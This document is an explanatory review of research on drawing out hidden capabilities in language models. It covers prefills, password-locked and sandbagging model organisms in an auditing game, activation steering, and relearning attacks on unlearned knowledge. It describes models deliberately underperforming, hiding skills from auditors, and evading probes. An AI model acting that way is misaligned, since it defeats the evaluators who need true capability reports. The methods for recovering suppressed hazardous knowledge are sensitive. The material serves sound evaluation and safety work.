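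Reading internal states worked much better for finding the secret word when the model was giving hints than when it was told to reveal the word. In the hint conversations, it raised the auditor's success rate from 42% with the hints alone to about 85%. A model can refuse without recalling the word, so its internal states may then contain little information about it. The researchers did not test prefills in these conversations, so the comparison in the table applies only to direct questions.

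Generic openings barely helped Sok's model but worked almost perfectly on two of Cywiński's three families, probably because the models had failed for different reasons. Sok's model started its answer with the wrong token, and a generic opening didn't supply the right one. Cywiński's models had learned to withhold an answer they already had, so an opening that committed them to answering was enough. Generic openings are therefore a good test for withholding but a poor test for failed recall.

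The exact opening still matters. Before the main test, Cywiński and colleagues tried ten openings per family on separate questions. All ten scored at least 98% for the encoded instruction, but scores for the user's gender ranged from 45% to 88%, with five openings close to chance. An auditor who had tried one of those five could easily have concluded that the model lacked this knowledge. The researchers could pick the best opening because they had planted the secrets.

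Planted secrets may also be easier to extract than ones that arise in ordinary training. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to avoid politically sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The main tests used 90 questions and two Qwen3 models that often gave false answers but occasionally gave true ones. Prefilling the models' replies reduced refusals and brought out more true facts. Prefilling the user's next message, the best method of 2025, made the answers less honest than they were with no intervention. The larger model often finished the user's message and then wrote another censored reply, while the smaller one tended to stop early. None of the methods they tried removed all false answers.

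Prefills are not always available or effective, either. The smaller Qwen3 model reasoned before it answered even when the researchers tried to prevent this, which makes a prefilled answer less effective. *Spilling the Beans (2025)* reports that Anthropic's API accepted prefilled replies at the time but OpenAI's did not. It also notes that prefills had recovered only partial hints about a model's hidden objective, which is harder to put into words than a gender or a short instruction.

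### What a successful or failed prefill shows

When a prefill contains part of the answer, success shows that the model can finish the answer from there. The more easily a model without the knowledge could do the same, the weaker the evidence that the model had stored the answer. Longer openings make success more likely but less informative. Sok and colleagues found that some opening fixed 81–85% of errors in the largest model of each family they tested, counting openings of any length up to and including the full answer. They caution against treating success with a long opening as recall.

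Success with an opening that contains none of the answer is much better evidence, provided that lucky guesses are unlikely and the tester can check the result. The check is needed because a prefill pushes the model to say something, whether or not it is true. An auditor who did not know the secret word could have recorded the model's wrong answer as correct.

If a prefill fails to elicit an answer, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Even the correct first token, the most informative one-token cue available, failed to fix about 40% of the errors that the two Llama models could solve by reasoning. Failure is even weaker evidence when the prefill contains none of the answer and nobody has tested it on a similar model with a known secret.

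An evaluator must know the answer to supply the most informative cue. Evaluators can do this for dangerous knowledge that experts already have, such as the steps for making a known weapon, but not for a weapon or an attack that nobody has thought of yet. They can still try many openings, as Sok and colleagues did with 36 letters and digits, but someone then has to work out which of the answers is right.

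An attacker who lacks the answer has the same difficulty, which limits the danger from knowledge that a model reveals only when given the answer's first words. This protection is weaker when candidate answers are easy to check. An attacker can often test every candidate hack on a copy of the target software and keep the one that works, so evaluators of hacking ability should do the same and count a success if any opening produces a working attack. Checking a laboratory procedure can take weeks and use scarce materials, so a long list of candidate answers would help a novice much less.

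## Models with deliberately hidden capabilities

When a prompt or a prefill elicits nothing from a commercial model, researchers can't tell how much it missed, because they don't know everything the model can do. They can measure this in models with a known hidden capability, such as the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues introduced in 2024. The measure is how much of a model's performance with the password an elicitation method recovers without it.

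A common measure compares three scores on the same test:

recovery = (score after elicitation − score while locked) / (score when unlocked − score while locked)

A method with a recovery of 0.3 has missed 70% of the hidden capability. Testers cannot calculate recovery for an ordinary model, because the calculation requires the unlocked score, which is what they are trying to find.

### How a password lock works

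Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model by training it to copy good answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. Their usual password was the innocent-looking sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" They inserted other irrelevant text into four-fifths of the training examples without the password, so that the model would learn to respond to the password rather than to any added text.

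The four main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. The locked models had about 7 billion weights. For the first three tasks, they learned to imitate a model with 1 billion weights that was very poor at mathematics. The researchers then tried to unlock them by fine-tuning without the password, and scored them on problems not used for locking or unlocking.

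On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole program or proof gives the model more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorize.

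Poor demonstrations recovered less of the hidden capability, however many there were. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which may have understated what the new model could do.

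Training on correct demonstrations could also fail to restore the model's full performance. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, training on the reference explanations never brought the model up to its performance with the password, probably because it could not imitate them well. These explanations were correct by definition, because the researchers scored every answer by how close it came to them. The model came very close to its full performance when it trained on explanations written by the strong model it had learned to copy during locking. Encoding specificity would predict roughly this result, since those explanations matched the form in which the model had learned the skill.

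Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on its best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. These methods recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining mistakes, but did worse in mathematics. A model imitating a very weak mathematician almost never answers correctly, so the training has almost nothing to reinforce. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) later trained reasoning models to follow strategies for underperforming. These models resisted reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored their abilities.

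### The auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which of their models had a lock, but outside testers do not have that knowledge. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a December 2025 report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an exercise that imitated the outside tester's situation. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models, and a "blue team" of the same size tried to work out which ones were hiding capabilities, and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning puzzles, programming, graduate-level science questions, tic-tac-toe, and hacking challenges in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden string of text.

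Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, had hidden capabilities. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that the red team had trained to imitate a model with 8 billion weights. Cedar did so on most of the tests, unless the prompt began with a string of normally unused tokens. Oak did so only on the hacking challenges, and it performed well on those if the description of its tools was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

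The red team also gave some models odd behaviors to mislead the blue team. The last two columns show the blue team's confidence, in percent, that each model was withholding capabilities.

| Model | What it was | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Withheld on most tests | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Withheld on hacking challenges only; overused double negatives | 93 | 49 |
| Baobab | Benign; overused double negatives | 92 | 92 |
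| Maple | Benign; sometimes switched languages | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | Benign; a small model padded to look larger | 95 | 95 |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes. It classified only Oak correctly. It was suspicious of all three benign models and declared only Cedar fit for release. The team's percentages probably exaggerate what the testers believed, because the rules required at least 90% for a withholding model and at most 50% for a benign one. But the team also ranked the models in the wrong order.

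Most of these judgments rested on prompting. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen instructions, including Bible verses and requests to do badly, hoping that a withholding model would improve more than an honest one. Benign models often improved as much or more. Cedar gained less from the prompts than Yew. Oak gained the most, including eight percentage points on the hacking challenges, but its gains overlapped with those of the benign models. Different models also responded to different prompts, so comparing them with a trusted model was misleading.

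The probes, which looked for signs of deception in the models' internal states, did better. Cedar was the only model with strongly raised scores across many tests. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team didn't trust the scores enough to act on them.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For a given test, it repeatedly trained the suspect model on a single transcript of a Claude model solving a problem that the suspect found difficult. Cedar then scored higher than it had with its password, and the blue team identified it correctly. The team also became less suspicious of Maple but changed its mind about Oak, so it finished with two right out of five, about what random guessing would give.

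The team had run out of time before it could train any model on a hacking demonstration. When the researchers trained Oak on one after the game, its score rose by about 35 points. Each hidden capability in the game therefore emerged after training on one correct demonstration of the right task, though for Oak the researchers already knew which task to demonstrate.

Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so by the formula above the recovery was 2.7. A recovery well above 1 means that training did more than undo the lock, and it may have taught the model something new. The testers also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test itself, which slightly inflated the results. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always replied in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration, and most models rose to nearly 100%.

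A single demonstration sometimes helped benign models too. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, so the blue team wrongly remained suspicious of it. This is a serious problem for testers trying to detect withholding. It matters much less to testers measuring what a model can do, who should use the higher score whether the lower one came from withholding or from a bad prompt. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus for now more on removing possible withholding through training than on detecting it.

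### A demonstration has to match the hidden task

The blue team had no time for hacking demonstrations, so it trained Oak on reasoning puzzles and programming instead and checked whether the model's hacking improved. It didn't, and the team's confidence that Oak was hiding capabilities fell from 93% to 49%. Fine-tuning a model on the wrong examples can therefore leave a tester worse informed than not fine-tuning it at all.

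The same shortcut worked on Cedar. One demonstration of a science question raised its score by 17 points on the hacking challenges and by 41 on tic-tac-toe. After the game, the researchers tested many more combinations and found the same contrast between Cedar and Oak. Training Cedar on almost any test improved its scores across tests, while a puzzle demonstration that raised Oak's puzzle score by seven points did not improve its hacking score.

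Oak's results indicate that fine-tuning, often described as a way around the search for the right prompt, also depends on the right cue, in this case the demonstration. The likely reason is that training changes a model's weights to the extent that its output differs from the demonstration. The lock did not cause Oak's errors on puzzles, so correcting them left the lock alone. On a hacking challenge, the lock was what made Oak's output differ from a good solution, so training weakened the lock.

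This mechanism differs from the one in Thomson and Tulving's experiments, where a cue brought back a memory without further learning, but the practical result is similar. A strong demonstration of an unrelated skill did nothing, just as the strong cue "white" did not help students recall BLACK when they had studied it with "train".

Another failure in the game fits the same explanation. The blue team trained the models to answer harmful requests. Refusals almost disappeared, but the training revealed no hidden capabilities, and most scores fell. The same method had unlocked models in earlier studies, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training examples much closer to the tests.

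The 2024 results seem to support the opposite conclusion. Greenblatt and colleagues found that 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics completely unlocked the other areas, and that unlocking also spread between mathematics and coding in a model with both skills locked. On the multiple-choice questions, it spread between subjects to varying degrees, even when each subject had its own password.

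The number of demonstrations doesn't explain the difference, because unlocking spread between areas even with only a few. The locks differed in how many kinds of task they covered. Greenblatt and colleagues locked their models in every area they tested, so a demonstration from any area contradicted what the model had learned to do without a password. If "imitate the weak model" is one general habit, training against it in algebra also weakens it in geometry. Cedar's lock was similarly broad. Oak had learned to perform normally on everything except one kind of task, so a demonstration of any other task had nothing to correct.

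A 2024 result also supports this reading. Greenblatt and colleagues left one subject out when they locked a model, but the lock spread to it anyway. Demonstrations from that subject then unlocked the model about as efficiently as if the subject had been included in the locking, so these locks behaved like general habits. The separate passwords are weaker evidence against the explanation than they seem, because those locks were also of lower quality, with the models doing better without the password and worse with it.

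Researchers could easily test this explanation by taking one base model, giving some copies a broad lock and others a lock on a single task, and unlocking all of them with the same demonstrations. Nobody has yet done this with everything else held equal, and Oak is only one model. It is also unclear how close a demonstration has to be to the locked task. The blue team tried puzzles, which were too far from hacking, and the researchers later tried the same set of hacking challenges, which was close enough. A demonstration of some other kind of hacking would fall between these two.

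Until someone finds out whether fine-tuning on one dangerous skill also unlocks others, the safe assumption for a tester is that it reveals little about them. If a model still fails at network attacks after training on demonstrations of them, that is good evidence that it lacks the skill. If the same model then fails at designing a toxin, the earlier training does little to strengthen the evidence that it can't design one, because a lock on toxin design might never have been active during that training.

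### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same locks

Fine-tuning does not beat prompting on every lock, even though it appeared stronger in the auditing game. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on two password-locked Mistral models that another group had built. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

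| Method | Base model | Model tuned to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled start of the reply | 57.0 | 50.3 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 |

Both kinds of prompting clearly beat both kinds of ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuning results varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 17 points in one case. The number of demonstrations may be part of the reason. Elsewhere in the paper, Niyigaba and colleagues mention fine-tuning with four and sixteen demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. If the Mistral models were also fine-tuned on only about four to sixteen demonstrations, the table shows much less than fine-tuning can achieve.

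The ranking of the methods also varied by model when the researchers instructed unlocked models to underperform. On general knowledge questions, Qwen3 32B scored 73% with five worked examples and 64% with full fine-tuning. A Mistral model with 24 billion weights scored 16% with the worked examples, which was lower than its score without them, and 68% with full fine-tuning.

Prompting probably did badly on Cedar because of how the red team built it. The red team trained Cedar to match both the weaker model's answers and the probabilities that model gave to every possible next token, and the rules allowed the team to train its models against the prompting methods it expected. In a trial game with simpler models, where the blue team did much better, prompting at least raised some suspicion of a withholding model that had gone unnoticed in the transcripts. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special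 effort to harden their locks against clever prompts, and they warn that models locked this way are a poor test of prompting.

A tester who doesn't know why a model fails therefore can't choose between prompting and fine-tuning in advance. Prompting takes few resources and sometimes recovers more capability, while fine-tuning is more dependable when there are enough good demonstrations of the task itself. It makes sense to try both and keep the higher score, after correcting both scores for guesses and leaks.

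### Changing the model's internal activations

Several papers from 2026 use a third method, which changes the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) but not the prompt or the weights. Earlier attempts at this had mostly failed on locked models, and researchers had recommended fine-tuning instead.

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recorded a model's activations while it was answering honestly and while it was withholding. They found the direction in which the two sets differed on average and moved the withholding model's activations to the honest position along it. They tested this on eleven password-locked Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On multiple-choice science questions, the method recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance, about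 as much as fine-tuning did. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough to find the direction.

A recording's usefulness depended on how the model had come to withhold answers, not on the subject of the questions. Recordings made on school science questions also brought out withheld answers about hazardous biology, but a direction taken from models told to underperform recovered almost nothing in models fine-tuned to do so. The recording also has to be made while the model is withholding. A model like Oak doesn't withhold on school science, so recordings made on those questions would contain nothing to compare.

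The method needs examples of honest behaviour, which a tester of a withholding model lacks. In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) used an answer key instead. They calculated what change in the activations would make the model prefer the correct answers to 40 questions, then applied the same change to new questions. Across six locked versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, this raised average accuracy from 5% to 85%. Fine-tuning reached 88%, and the honest models scored 92%.

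The starting score of 5% is a reason for caution because it is far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that scores this low must be using its knowledge to avoid the correct answers, and any tester would notice. It has already done most of the retrieval, so a change that stops it from avoiding the correct answers may be enough to reveal the capability. A model that imitates a weaker one, as Cedar did, gives no such sign, and the result may not carry over to it.

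These methods failed on some locks. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, the same three researchers changed the activations at a single layer, one of the successive stages of a model's computation, in three models. This worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a typical recovery of 96%. It failed at every layer on models that had gone through circuit breaking, extra training that scrambles the activations whenever the password is missing. Replaying the traces that the password leaves in the model's memory of the prompt restored the capability, but obtaining those traces requires the password.

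Le and colleagues also failed to unlock their own circuit-broken models, either by changing activations or by fine-tuning. Their method seemed to recover 89% of the hidden performance in another group's circuit-broken model when scored by which answer letter the model preferred. When the model had to write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35%. Multiple-choice scores can therefore overstate, as well as understate, what an attacker would get out of a model.

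Outside testers can rarely use any of this, because it requires access to the model's internals. Developers have that access, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

### Whether artificial locks are too easy

All of these results come from capabilities that researchers hid on purpose, usually with brief fine-tuning. This kind of hiding may be shallow, so methods that recover these capabilities might fail on capabilities that a model hides, or fails to show, when researchers didn't cause this.

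There is good evidence that many locks are fragile. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, researchers told a reasoning model to fail at Olympiad mathematics and do its best at everything else. Some kinds of training on unrelated material restored much of its mathematical ability, including, in one version, training on ordinary chat in the style of a pirate. The training had made the model worse at following instructions in general, including the instruction to fail, so the recovery only resembles the spread across tasks that Oak did not show. The researchers also tried to train withholding into the weights, but had trouble getting it to survive even the pirate training.

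Greenblatt and colleagues tested the objection with tiny models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Some learned the functions first and got the lock later, while others learned with the lock in place from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small. This result may not hold for commercial models, which are far larger than these 18-million-weight models and learn much more complex skills.

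Compared with ordinary failures of recall, password locks are probably easier to overcome by fine-tuning and harder to overcome by prompting. The hidden skill is fresh and prominent, because the researchers had usually trained the model to do well at exactly this task whenever it saw the password, so a single demonstration could bring that behaviour back. An obscure skill learned from a few training documents would be less prominent, and Greenblatt and colleagues expect that it could take many more demonstrations to bring out. Prompting is harder because locked models are trained to perform badly on every prompt without the password, whereas nobody trains an ordinary model to ignore good prompts. The poor results of prompting in the auditing game are therefore weak evidence about how well it works on a model that hasn't been trained to underperform.

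A model that understood it was being tested and withheld its capabilities strategically might perform well whenever it suspected training and badly elsewhere, and so keep its policy through the fine-tuning. The password-locked models could not do this because they only followed a fixed rule. But a model that had to decide when to underperform might reveal the decision in its written reasoning. Cedar and Oak left no such trace because they had no decision to make. Taylor and colleagues conclude that real withholding could be easier or harder to detect than it was in their models, and they urge caution about their success with one demonstration.

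Failures to elicit a hidden capability generalize better than successes. If training on puzzles cannot open a simple lock on hacking, there is little reason to expect it to work against a model that hides its hacking ability more cleverly. In a game with two withholding models, one demonstration opened every lock, but both were built from the same Llama model, so this is weak evidence that it would open another lock.

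## Whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or teaches it

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can change the capability a tester wants to measure. If a model fails a test, is trained on some examples and then passes, it may have had the capability all along, or the examples may have taught it. Both are probably true of Oak, the model in the auditing game that gained more from one hacking demonstration than from its password.

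If fine-tuning revealed a capability the model already had, the earlier tests missed it, and a user with a better prompt might bring it out without any training. If fine-tuning taught the capability, the earlier results were correct for the model tested. Both cases can produce the same pair of before-and-after scores, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

### Savings in relearning

Psychologists faced an earlier version of this problem when studying memory. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and measured how much less effort it took to learn them again. This reduction in effort, called savings, can reveal traces of memory too faint for recall. But as *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (2015) points out, measuring savings requires relearning the material. The test therefore changes the memory it measures, just as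 fine-tuning changes the model being tested.

People may also learn faster the second time for reasons that have little to do with the old material. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) describes how one of the team, Denis Cousineau, returned after 22 years to a task in which he had searched displays for certain shapes. He was still fast with the old shapes, but he also did better with a new set than he had when he first started the task. In *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning* (2023), people relearned an adjustment to their movements faster than they had first learned it, but the improvement was entirely in the part of the adjustment that fades quickly, and the lasting part came back no faster than before.

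*A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) describes a method that the psychologist Thomas Nelson found in 1971 for separating memory from general practice. People learn pairs of numbers and nouns, such as 17–QUEEN, and take a test weeks later. The experimenter keeps about half of the pairs they miss and shuffles the numbers and nouns in the rest, so that 96–CHAIR and 44–BOOK become 96–BOOK and 44–CHAIR. Everyone then studies the old and new pairs together. The words and numbers in both kinds of pair are equally familiar, and the same person learns them in the same session, so only a surviving memory of the link between number and noun can make the old pairs easier to learn.

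Nelson reported in 1978 that old pairs had this advantage even when people could neither recall nor recognize them. Groninger and Groninger repeated the experiment but first had their 35 students learn the 20 pairs until they could recognize each one, which should have favored recognition. Two to four weeks later, the students took a recall test twice and then tried to match all the numbers with all the nouns. After one more look at the pairs they had failed on both kinds of test, they recalled 38.3% of the old pairs and 25.3% of the new ones within eight seconds.

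So some of the links had survived, but the result is weak evidence about any particular pair. Students learned a quarter of the new pairs from a single look, and a correct answer was only about one and a half times as likely for an old pair as for a new one. Without new pairs for comparison, a tester who retrained people on the old pairs and saw a score of 38% would have learned nothing about what was in memory beforehand. The result also depends on the tests that the students failed. Matching twenty numbers with twenty nouns is hard, and an easier recognition test might have detected some of the surviving links. When the students had unlimited time to recall the relearned pairs, the gap between old and new pairs shrank to seven percentage points, which was barely significant.

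It is less clear what survived. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) compares relearning to putting a 2-gram weight on top of a 3-gram one. Seeing the answer adds to whatever is already in memory, and the sum may be enough for recall when neither part would be. Groninger and Groninger suggest that seeing the pair again may also work as a cue. A student who first learned 49–MONEY by thinking of the gold rush of 1849 might think of it again only on seeing the number and word together. Savings could therefore arise because the lesson completed a partial memory, as in Nelson's account, or because it made a complete memory accessible.

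The longest interval for this kind of test is probably Richard Atkinson's. Maxcey and colleagues had him relearn words from lists he had memorized for his 1954 dissertation, some in the original order and some scrambled. Over 15 passes, he correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words in the original order and 1.6 in the scrambled order, without noticing that any of the words came from the dissertation. The team calls the result only suggestive because he was the only participant.

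### How few weights are enough

Another way to find out what training added is to limit how much it can add. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters and left the rest of the model fixed. They measured how much this closed the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, while closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. The pattern held across different task formats and subjects, across several model sizes and families, and for models trained to reason.

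If each parameter is a 16-bit number, a hundred of them can hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 characters of plain text. A broad skill seems unlikely to fit in that space, so the model must already have contained most of what the improvement required. This argument weakens as the number of parameters grows, since ten thousand could in principle hold 20,000 characters, or several pages of instructions.

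But training can close half the gap without recovering half the skill. Suppose a pretrained model scores zero on a four-option test because it rambles and never names a letter. If training teaches it only to name one, it will score 25% by guessing, which closes half the gap if full fine-tuning reaches 50%. This can't easily explain a pattern that holds across task formats, but it is a reason to check the starting score. The result is also about tasks on which fine-tuning helps, and it doesn't show how many parameters it would take to teach something the model really lacked.

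*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to a comparison of that kind. Fine-tuning on just 29 chains of reasoning from another model, DeepSeek R1, brought out substantial reasoning ability in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse at reasoning, although they got better at predicting such text. If the 29 examples had contained the skill, the small models should have picked up more of it. But a large model may learn more from each example. Nelson's control was cleaner because the same person learned both the old and the new pairs.

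### Measuring how much a model learned

Two models can begin and end training with the same scores but differ in how much they had to learn. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures that amount in bits.

They explain the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same training recipe. Both have the questions in a training set, but only Alice has the answers, or labels. She sends Bob the labels one at a time, using a code based on the model's predictions, so that labels with a higher predicted probability take fewer bits. A label with a predicted probability of 25% takes 2 bits, and one with a probability of 93% takes about 0.1. The number of bits is also the model's loss on that label. After each label, Alice and Bob both train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical and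 later labels usually take fewer bits.

Some of the cost would remain even with a fully trained model, because its predictions are imperfect. Excess description length (EDL) leaves that part out:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first label before the model learns from it, and so on up to label *n*. *L* is the final model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two models each train on 100 labels, and the loss of each starts at 2 bits per label and ends at 0.1. Model A's loss drops after one example, while Model B's falls evenly over all 100.

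| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the losses | 2 + 99 × 0.1 = 11.9 | 100 × 1.05 = 105 |
| Cost with the final model | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 100 × 0.1 = 10 |
| Excess description length | 1.9 bits | 95 bits |

Testing the two models before and after training would show no difference between them, but Model B absorbed fifty times as much information. Model A's two bits are enough to choose among four possibilities, so it may only have needed to learn which of its existing abilities the tester wanted it to use. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all reasonable replies, and a single example is enough to show which kind the tester wants.

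Memorizing the training set doesn't raise the total. If the labels are random choices among four options, the model may memorize them all, but each new label still takes about 2 bits to encode, and so does each label in the final test, so the difference is roughly zero.

A low total is not enough to show that the capability was there, though, because a model that has barely started learning has one too. Donoway and colleagues work this out for a task made up of *K* separate pieces, each of which lowers the loss by Δ bits once the model has seen it. If each example covers one piece at random, the expected total after *n* examples is about

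*K*Δ × [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) e^(−*n*/*K*)].

With 50 pieces worth 2 bits each, ten examples give a total of 1.8 bits, about the same as for Model A. But Model A has finished learning, while the model learning the 50 pieces has closed only 18% of the distance to its final loss. To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to repeat the training with sets of several sizes and compare the bits per example. For the task with 50 pieces, they rise from 0.18 at ten examples to 0.60 at ninety, then fall to 0.20 at five hundred. For Model A, they fall from the start because examples after the first add no new information.

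The number also depends on how the model was trained. If a lower learning rate had kept Model A at 2 bits for ten labels, its total would have been 19. A model that is confident in wrong answers, as a password-locked model like those of Greenblatt and colleagues might be, could assign the right answer a probability of one in a thousand, and the first label alone would then take about 10 bits.

A more basic objection is that EDL measures how much information a model absorbs from training, not whether it already had the skill being trained. A model might learn from one example to answer every question with the question's last word, though it had never done so before. Its EDL would be low, just as it would be for a skill the model already had. Donoway and colleagues accept that EDL doesn't measure knowledge in any deeper sense.

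### Testing the measure on known knowledge

*Bits That Count* (2026) applied EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When the model already had a capability, a few bits from a single example could unlock a large share of its best performance. Teaching a new capability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits.

The most important experiments are those in which the researchers controlled what a model knew beforehand, because it would be circular to count a capability as present on the grounds that it took few bits to unlock. In one, Donoway and colleagues taught a model multiplication in ordinary operator notation before training it on the target task. This reduced the information it needed for that task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern of bits per example changed from that of teaching to that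 of elicitation. Shuffling the labels brought the measure close to zero, as it should. The experiments included Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion.

That is good evidence that prior knowledge lowers the total, but it doesn't supply a threshold. A tester who finds that a commercial model needed 300 bits to learn a laboratory task can't tell whether 300 is a lot without comparing it to the total for a similar model known to lack the skill. The theory so far covers only fine-tuning on labeled examples, and none of the tasks named in either paper is dangerous.

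### Facts that unlearning was meant to remove

Unlearning is further training that should leave a model as if it had never seen certain data. Researchers can apply Nelson's comparison to it by testing whether the facts return faster than a model without them would learn them. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) ran this test on versions of Llama 2 that had unlearned facts about made-up authors. Models treated with three common unlearning methods quickly recovered the facts when fine-tuned on them. Models treated with the paper's own method recovered them more slowly, but still faster than a model retrained without the facts learned them.

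Leaving out the retrained model can be badly misleading, as *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) found with small image classifiers. After the networks had unlearned a class of images, the paper refitted only their last layer, using examples of every class. It also compared each network's internal features with those of the original. The table gives percentage accuracy on the removed class for handwritten digits.

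| Network | After refitting the last layer | After mapping its features onto the original's |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| Retrained without the class | 95.3 | 58.6 |
| Unlearned by one of three methods | 96.8 to 98.5 | 84.1 to 96.5 |

The retrained network reached 95.3% even though it had never seen the class, because features learned from other digits were good enough for the new one. An unlearned network scored only slightly higher after refitting, at 96.8%, so its score is weak evidence that it had retained the class. Comparing the networks' features distinguishes them much better.

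Nobody will retrain a commercial language model from scratch to get a control, but training on some of the removed facts and testing on others takes less compute. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) measures recovered knowledge on held-out questions of this kind, including sets about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. It also notes that the size of a gain is hard to interpret when models start from different scores, so it compares models with nearly equal starting scores.

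Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, kept the missing answers out of the fine-tuning text in a more revealing way. They took a Llama 2 model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, and made it unlearn ten of the authors. They tested whether it could still give those ten authors' full names, for example when asked who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. They then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions. One set asked for other facts about the ten authors, and the other asked for full names in the same kind of sentence, but about authors the model had never unlearned.

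The questions with the same sentence form consistently restored more names. For one unlearning method, they restored some names after a few updates, when the questions about the missing authors had restored none. The questions about the missing authors were less effective even though their answers contained the names being tested. For example, one answer gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. But that answer goes from the name to the birthplace, while the test required the name, so we would expect it to help little because of the reversal curse.

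This is about as clear a case as fine-tuning can provide of revealing a capability. The names are invented, the scoring required the exact full name, and the more effective training set didn't contain them, so the model can only have got them from its own weights. The result also adds to the evidence from Oak that a demonstration has to match what is hidden, although for Oak the match was in the kind of task and here it was in the form of the sentence.

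Similarity in sentence form may not fully explain why fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge. On a benchmark about Harry Potter, Yoon and colleagues found that training on "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as training on text about the books. Their explanation is that the filler was about as similar to the test questions as the other texts were, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. That is a crude measure of sentence form, and it seems at least as likely that the unlearning was so shallow that almost any further training disturbed it.

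Results with fictitious authors may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining, which is where most dangerous knowledge would come from. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that models which handle both images and text lost pretrained knowledge more slowly than knowledge added by fine-tuning. The paper gives a mathematical reason. Restoring the weights from before fine-tuning removes the added facts without harming anything else, but under the paper's assumptions, removing pretrained knowledge always does some other harm to the model.

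### Partly stored capabilities and answer formats

This section has so far treated a capability as either present in the weights or absent, but much of what a tester cares about will be partly present. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes suppression, in which the knowledge persists and only the output changes, from partial weakening of the knowledge and from true forgetting. *UIPE* (2025) found that a model could also infer unlearned facts from related facts it still had, and that it forgot more thoroughly when the researchers removed the related facts too.

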